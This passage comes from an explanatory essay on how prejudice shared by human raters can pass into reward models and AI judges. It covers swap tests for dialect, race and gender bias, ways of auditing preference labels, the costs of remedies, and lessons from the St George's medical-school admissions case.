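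A smaller gap in average scores could still do more harm, because the models' scores also varied less. Suppose a learner's email and a native speaker's email deserve the same score, but human raters give the learner's 0.57 points less on average, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If two raters score one email each, the native speaker's email comes out ahead 66 per cent of the time. An AI judge with a gap of 0.3 and a random error of 0.2 would put it ahead 86 per cent of the time. A reward model fitted to these results would learn a reward gap of 0.65 from the human raters and 1.78 from the AI judge. The error sizes are invented, but the example shows why average scores alone can't establish that an AI judge is fairer.

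The models' scores also differed by learners' first language in 17 of 18 tests. Orita and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind in the human ratings, but human ratings are noisier, so a small difference would have been harder to detect. The models may also have been responding to real differences in the learners' Japanese.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared 23 models with 971 people who had rated the offensiveness, politeness or intimacy of 7,210 short texts. For each text, they measured how closely a model's probabilities for the five possible ratings matched the ratings from each demographic group, with 1 for a perfect match. Models without instruction training matched White raters better than Black raters by 0.089 on average, equivalent to moving about 36 per cent of the model's probability by one point on the rating scale.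 In instruction-trained models, the difference was 0.047. A match can look worse when a group has fewer raters. Adjusting for this shrank the gaps, but the order of the groups mostly stayed the same.

The average human rating was also closer to White raters' ratings than to Black raters' on all three tasks. On offensiveness, measured from 0 to 1, White raters were 0.018 below the average of all raters and Black raters were 0.052 above it. A reward model fitted to everyone's pooled ratings would therefore probably be closer to White raters too, so these results don't show that the AI judges were worse than the pooled human ratings.

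A developer might try to correct this by telling the judge to answer as a member of a particular group. Occhipinti and colleagues found that telling instruction-trained models to answer as a Black rater made them match Black raters slightly less well, by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 on offensiveness. The instruction raised the models' offensiveness ratings by 0.080, more than the 0.052 by which Black raters differed from the average. Telling the models to answer as a woman raised those ratings by 0.039, even though women rated offensiveness almost exactly at the average. The models seem to have applied a stereotype of each group.

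### Biases without a human comparison

Other experiments have tested AI judges more widely but without human raters. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) ran swap tests on 19 models from nine organizations. When a short self-introduction was written in African American Language instead of Standard American English, the models were 77 percentage points less likely to call its tone professional and about 31 points less likely to call the writer hireable. All 19 models showed both penalties, so averaging several judges would not have removed them.

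Swapping names gave the opposite result for hiring. All 19 models rated people with names associated with Black Americans as more hireable, by 3 points on average. Törnberg suggests that developers may have overcorrected for the kind of discrimination that is easiest to check. A developer who tested a judge only with names could conclude that it favoured Black applicants and miss a much larger penalty for dialect.

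Preference labels normally come from comparing two answers to a prompt side by side, and this format may make an AI model's dialect bias worse. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning in the two dialects. The models associated African American Language with traits such as incoherence and lack of sophistication, and the association was mostly stronger when they were given both tweets together. For DeepSeek-V3, the effect grew by 52 per cent on average. However, the answers compared for preference labels may not differ in dialect.

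An AI judge can also add biases that people don't have. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a model gave lower ratings than human raters did to teaching assistants' feedback to students, and higher ratings to AI-written feedback. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that AI judges generally favoured texts from their own model family, even when no label named the author, though Claude Sonnet was an exception. This preference matters for AI feedback because a developer may use one of its own models to judge another, as Anthropic did.

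### The case for AI judges

Written principles are far easier to examine than a large set of labels. Bai and colleagues point out that nobody can read tens of thousands of human choices and summarize their combined effect, but anyone can read 16 sentences. Developers can also change a principle and relabel all their data without hiring and instructing new raters. Anthropic has published its current constitution, so outsiders can compare it with how Claude behaves. But the principles alone aren't enough to predict the labels, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs may not always follow the constitution.

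Bai and colleagues also give an example of AI feedback avoiding a fault in human labels. Their earlier raters had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and a chatbot trained on those choices often refused to discuss sensitive subjects. The chatbot trained with AI feedback was almost never evasive and usually explained its objections. But the earlier raters had chosen the more harmless answer, and a refusal is harmless. Better instructions might have fixed the human labels too, so the example is stronger evidence for changing the standard than for replacing people.

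AI judges are cheap to use and to test. Lee, Phatale and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Törnberg collected more than four million judgments, which would be impractical with a human panel. A model can also rate two versions of a text separately without remembering the first. Some errors are regular enough to correct. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that models consistently marked grammar more harshly than people did, and suggests estimating the difference from a small set of human marks, though this correction would only bring the models closer to the human markers.

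In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that AI judges are consistent. They asked people and models to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic, and checked the estimates against the answers of at least 50 members of each group. One estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average answer from three to five group members.

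Three to five people is a low standard. If 30 per cent of a group would call a comment toxic, one member's yes-or-no answer, as an estimate of that share, has an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Averaging four members' answers reduces the error to 0.21/4, or about 0.05, so a model with a typical error of 23 percentage points would do equally well. Asking more group members keeps reducing the error, but Amin and colleagues found that asking the same model repeatedly helped only a little, because its answers had little noise and most of the remaining error was bias.

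AI judges aren't perfectly consistent, either. Lee, Phatale and colleagues found that the order of the two answers affected the judge's choice, especially with smaller models, so they ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. When a single AI judge labels everything, its errors affect all the labels, whereas one prejudiced rater in a pool affects only some of them.

### What would show that AI labels have less shared bias?

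Lee, Phatale and colleagues trained separate reward models on human labels and AI labels, starting from the same network, and tuned a language model with each. This was close to the right experiment, but they compared the results by overall quality, not by whether each model treated groups or dialects differently.

A test for shared bias would add pairs of answers that differ only in an irrelevant trait, so that a fair judge would choose each version half the time. Human raters and the AI judge would both label the pairs in random order. If people chose the version in the standard dialect 60 per cent of the time and the judge chose it 52 per cent of the time, replacing the human labels with the judge's would reduce the fitted reward gap from 0.405 to 0.08. The test would have to cover several traits, since Törnberg's results for names and dialect were in opposite directions. Where a trait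 might be relevant, as grammar is to clarity, researchers would also need a standard that came from neither the raters nor the judge, such as whether readers could follow the instructions in each answer.

The researchers would then tune the same model separately on each set of labels and compare the tuned models' outputs, because training can enlarge a small gap. If the model tuned on AI labels treated the matched versions more evenly, that would be good evidence that the AI judge had less bias than the people it replaced, even though it might well agree with them less often.

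## How can copied bias be found and corrected?

Discrimination by a program can be easier to prove than discrimination by a person, because a program can't run without specific weights, while people seldom have to state how much weight they gave each fact. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*, accept that algorithms can increase the risk of discrimination but argue that their specificity also makes it easier to detect.

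The St George's case supports this argument because Collier got his evidence by changing two entries on one form. The same test would not have worked on a human selector, who would have remembered the first version.

Testers can check a neural reward model for bias, but they can't read its penalties from a list as they could with Franglen's rules. The model may have 8 billion weights, none of which stands for a name or a sex. A tester can run it twice on the same answer with one detail changed, and repeat this thousands of times. These tests can prove and measure a bias, but not explain it. They also require access to the model. Collier could walk into an open office, but most people who use a chatbot never see the reward model that shaped it.

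### Swap tests on a reward model

*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) describes a swap test that puts "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of the same answer. The test isolates the effect of those words, but users and raters rarely see answers that begin like this.

Demir, Shen and colleagues, working mostly at Meta, ran a more natural test in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026). They wrote 1,737 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a person was black or white, or female or male, and that they judged should get the same answer. A language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a public reward model from the Skywork family scored each answer under both prompts in its pair. The team kept only answers with no gendered or racial words to change, so the text was identical under both prompts.

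The same answer scored higher under the white prompt in 69 per cent of comparisons and under the male prompt in 74 per cent. The size of the difference depended on which prompt the answer was originally written for.

| | White minus black prompt | Male minus female prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the white or male prompt | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Answers to the black or female prompt | +0.153 | +0.088 |
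| Average of the two rows | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Half the difference between them | 0.089 | 0.146 |

The average difference is a constant bonus for white and male prompts, and it has no effect on training because the usual algorithm subtracts the average reward of the 16 answers to a prompt from the reward of each. If every answer to the male prompt gets an extra 0.234, their average also rises by 0.234 and the bonus cancels. The bonus would matter if a developer used one cut-off for answers to different prompts, as St George's did for applicants.

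The last row does affect training. It is a bonus for answers that suit the person in the prompt, and it doesn't cancel, because some of the 16 answers cater to that person's sex or race more than others. Suppose one answer was written for a man and one for a woman, and they earn equal rewards on average over a male and a female prompt. Under the male prompt, the answer written for a man earns 0.146 more, which corresponds to a 54 per cent preference. With β at 0.1, the training formula turns this gap into odds of about 4 to 1 in that answer's favour.

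Demir and colleagues then trained a small language model on these rewards. Its answers became more helpful, but the differences between groups grew, in yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan and in the tone and substance of longer answers. Before training, the reward model had scored answers written for either group almost equally under the same prompt, but afterwards it gave clearly higher scores to those written for the group in the prompt. This fits the explanation, although the team did not repeat the training with a reward model that lacked the bonus.

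The test covers one reward model and explicit words such as "black" and "woman". Törnberg's AI judges favoured names associated with Black Americans and penalized African American Language, so a reward model could pass one swap test and fail another. The result also doesn't show whether the bonus came from raters or from the underlying network.

### Agreement by group

A developer can also check whether a reward model agrees with its raters equally often on different kinds of text. A model that agrees with them on 75 per cent of 1,000 comparisons may agree on 76 per cent of the 900 in mainstream English but only 66 per cent of the 100 in another dialect. The overall figure hides this difference because the second group is small.

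As with the essay-scoring programs, this breakdown can expose errors the model added but not those it copied. Equal agreement rates can also hide errors in opposite directions. A program might disagree with the selectors about 10 per cent of men, all of whom it invites, and 10 per cent of women, all of whom it refuses.

### Inspecting the labels

Developers can check raters' choices for a shared bias before they train anything. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this by counting how often the preferred answer was the one with a list. A swap test on the raters is stricter. Half of them compare an answer in mainstream English with a fixed rival, and the other half compare a dialect version of the answer with the same rival. No rater sees both versions, so none can guess the purpose. The developer would need roughly 1,600 independent choices in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting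 a 5-percentage-point difference in how often raters choose each version.

Raters' working conditions, as well as their opinions, may affect which answers they prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who spend long periods on distressing material may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. This is a hypothesis. Public evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, and little of it covers people who compare chatbot answers.

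Their proposed audit would be useful even if the hypothesis is wrong. It checks whether raters' choices drift during a session or over months, change with the topic, or shift for many raters at once, for instance after new instructions. If the drift disappears once the auditor controls for the topic, the instructions and the chatbot version, the hypothesis loses support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference data often include the time of each choice but don't reliably identify the rater, which makes drift within a session hard to see.

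Collecting more labels doesn't remove a shift that raters share. In one illustration, a fifth of the labels come from raters whose choices have moved 15 percentage points towards one kind of answer. An even split becomes 53 to 47, and the fitted reward gap is 0.12 however many labels are collected.

Shared conditions also make the shift harder to detect. Suppose 1,000 raters each make one choice, working in teams of 200, and teammates' choices have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction divides the number of raters by 1 + 199 × 0.1, or 20.9, so they provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. The margin of error on an even split is then about 14 points instead of 3, and an auditor could not reliably detect a 3-point shift. Nobody has measured the correlation among such raters, but an auditor who assumes it is zero may be far too confident.

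### Comparison with an outcome

None of these checks can settle whether a preference was justified. For that, someone needs a result that the judges did not produce.

*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the method of comparison can change the measured gap between groups. The study covers 2.2 million occasions between 2008 and 2011 on which New York police stopped a pedestrian and decided whether to frisk them for weapons. Officers frisked 44 per cent of the White people they stopped, 57 per cent of the Black people and 58 per cent of the Hispanic people. The usual statistical test, which compares people with the same recorded characteristics, put the gap at only 3 to 4 percentage points.

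That test adjusts for too much. Officers had recorded details such as "furtive movements", which correlated with race but poorly predicted whether someone had a weapon. Adjusting for such a detail treats it as a good reason to frisk. Jung and colleagues instead used searches from the first two years to estimate each person's chance of carrying a weapon, then compared people stopped in the next two years who had the same estimated chance. The gap was about 15 points, slightly larger than with no adjustment, because the White people police stopped were more likely to be armed.

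The principle comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees and had little to do with job performance. Comparing only employees with equal schooling would have made the policy look fair. The same caution applies to McManus and colleagues' study of medical schools, which adjusted for type of school and date of application. If those factors poorly predict who will make a good doctor, the real disadvantage may have been larger than the study's estimate.

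The method has a familiar weakness, because officers learned whether someone was armed only if they searched them. Jung and colleagues therefore calculated how wrong their estimates would have to be to overturn the result. Large gaps remained even if the estimated chances of carrying a weapon were off by an average of half the overall rate at which frisks found one.

Copied bias is easier to check for in a reward model than in a school's admissions algorithm. A school never learns how a rejected applicant would have done, but a developer can test both the answer that raters chose and the one they rejected. For example, the developer can run two computer programs, or have two groups of readers try to follow two sets of instructions. A poem or a condolence letter may have no such result, and then the developer can only compare the raters' choice with other people's opinions.

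### What the remedies cost

Correcting a bias that a reward model shares with its raters lowers its agreement with them, as it would have at St George's. Suppose raters choose the version with an irrelevant trait in 60 per cent of otherwise equal pairs, such pairs make up a tenth of a test, and the reward model agrees with raters on 75 per cent of the rest.

| The reward model's choice in the equal pairs | Agreement on those pairs | Agreement overall |
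|---|---|---|
| Always the version with the trait | 60% | 73.5% |
| Either version, at random | 50% | 72.5% |
| Always the version without it | 40% | 71.5% |

Removing the bias costs one point overall, which a developer could easily mistake for a slightly worse model.

Deleting the sensitive field is the easiest remedy but often the weakest, because other details can reveal the same information. It can also do harm in a chatbot, since some medical questions have different correct answers for women and men, and the chatbot can't match its answer to the person's sex if it never receives that information.

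Rebalancing the preference data has a stronger effect. The reward model that Cai and colleagues trained to prefer women cut the share of videos showing a man from 90 to 65 per cent. They chose not to train a neutral reward model, arguing that it would reinforce the generator's existing skew. By the earlier formula, a neutral reward would leave the odds unchanged rather than worsen the skew, but it still wouldn't correct it.

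A deliberate counter-bias suits only one starting point. Reducing the share of videos showing men from 90 to 65 per cent divides the odds of a video showing a man by about five. The same change in odds would leave men in only 17 per cent of videos from a generator that began with equal numbers. A correction can also be uneven in ways that an average doesn't show. After tuning, men appeared in about 55 per cent of the videos of East Asian people but about 70 per cent of those of Black people. The shift towards women was also large in activities such as baking and sweeping, so a generator could approach equal numbers overall while its videos became more stereotyped.

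A developer can also correct the training instead of the labels. Demir and colleagues tried scoring every answer under both prompts of a pair and using the average. An answer that scores 10 under one prompt and 2 under the other averages 6, so it beats an answer that scores 5 under both. The trained model also began to add paragraphs of unrequested commentary about race or gender, possibly because these scored well under either prompt.

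Their best method rewrites the answers to the male prompt to refer to a woman, then scores them under the female prompt alongside the answers written for a woman. It penalizes any difference between the two average scores, and does the same with the genders swapped. AI judges gave this method the highest marks for treating groups alike. It also earned about as much reward as ordinary training, though the team measured this on prompts that mentioned no race or gender, where the correction had the least to change. Doubling the correction's strength lowered the reward. All the methods slowed the growth of bias during training, but none kept it at its starting level.

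Modelling groups of raters separately works best when the groups disagree. In the earlier example, where one rater in five always picked the output with an irrelevant trait, separate models would show a 100 per cent preference in one group and none in the other. This approach can also improve agreement: Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research in which models that preserved individual raters' views did better than models of the majority on some subjective tasks. But it needs more labels and a record of who the raters are, and someone must still decide how much each group's score counts. If all the groups share a prejudice, each model will have it too.

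Of these remedies, only changing the label can correct a prejudice that all the raters share and nobody has identified. Defrance and colleagues' student data suggest that the loss of agreement may be worth accepting. A developer might replace "Which answer do you prefer?" with a test of whether the answer is correct. But the new label needs as much scrutiny as the old one, because an easily measured result may leave out much of what made an answer good.

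### Who decides what counts as bias

A swap test measures a difference, but someone has to judge whether that difference is wrong. Demir and colleagues used an AI model to sort their 2,582 pairs of prompts into three categories, under a policy they had written with experts. In the first, the answers should be the same, as with cooking instructions for a black and a white user. In the second, the answers should differ, as when a user asks for a list of notable filmmakers who are women instead of men. In the third, either a tailored or a general answer is acceptable, as with advice before a blind date. The team acknowledges that these categories rest on contestable judgments, and decided not to release its scoring criteria to avoid presenting them as the truth.

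*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) argues that disputes about what is fair belong to democratic politics. In 2016, Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost, and a Black resident's chance of living in an eligible area was less than half that of a White resident. Researchers can define fairness in a way that makes this fair or unfair, but they have no special authority to say how far a company must make up for past injustice. Choosing an outcome as the label doesn't avoid the problem. Narayanan's example is organ transplants, where algorithms have put the total benefit to patients ahead of other ideas of who deserves an organ, with little public debate.

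British law already prohibited a medical school from deducting points for a foreign name, which made that case easier to decide. No law governs how a chatbot should weigh dialect, warmth or deference, so at present the developers and the people who write their raters' instructions mostly decide.

Narayanan argues more broadly that fairness is a property of the whole organization that makes a decision, including its staff and appeal procedures, and that it is a mistake to ask whether an algorithm is fair by itself. For example, testing risk scores alone would not have revealed a disparity that arose when Kentucky courts began to use them. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly White rural counties became more lenient in setting bail than judges in mixed urban ones.

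Narayanan points out that companies selling hiring software advertise their bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never allowed independent tests of whether the software predicts job performance. A program that scored applicants at random would pass a bias audit. One video-interview tool gave the same candidate a much higher score when investigators added a bookshelf to the background.

The history of St George's supports much of this, because the program survived both a review and a warning from inside the school. But Collier's test on a single form finally gave him the evidence to stop it. Narayanan and his co-authors describe fairness measures as diagnostics, which seems the right way to use them.

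### The Commission's recommendations and rater pools

The Commission's 1988 recommendations were mostly about the organization. *A Blot on the Profession* reports the Commission's view that everyone involved in selection is responsible for finding out what the program contains and should be trained to recognize discrimination. The Commission also recommended that no one person have sole responsibility for any stage, and that the national application form ask about racial origin so that schools could compare the people they accepted with the people who applied.

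Nobody has to follow these rules when training a reward model, but each has a plausible equivalent.

| Recommendation in 1988 | Equivalent for a reward model |
|---|---|
| Staff find out what the program contains | Everyone who trains a model on the rewards can see the raters' instructions, where the labels came from and the results of swap tests |
| Selectors learn to recognize discrimination | Instructions name traits that raters should ignore, and the developer checks whether they do |
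| No one person controls a stage | Different people write the instructions, manage the raters and test the reward model |
| The form records racial origin | Each label carries a code for the rater, the time and the version of the instructions, with background details that raters agree to give |

The first is harder to follow than it was in 1988. Franglen's colleagues could have read his rules, but an AI company's staff can learn how a reward model behaves only from the tests someone has thought to run.

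The reasoning behind the last recommendation applies almost exactly to preference data. The editorial points out that a count of minority students means little without a count of applicants. Similarly, the share of preferred answers written in a dialect means little unless the developer knows what share of the answers shown to raters were in that dialect. The image datasets in which White people were the largest group among the preferred pictures had the same problem.

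Recording raters' backgrounds reduces their privacy. The editorial calls it ironic that protecting minorities requires identifying them on a form, and contractors with insecure jobs may have better reasons than medical applicants to keep such details private. A developer could have an outside body hold the information and release only group totals.

The Commission criticized staff who knew about the bias and kept quiet. In reward modeling, raters are often the first to notice that their instructions reward something odd. Many work for an outside contractor, so they need a way to report it to someone at the AI company who can change the instructions.
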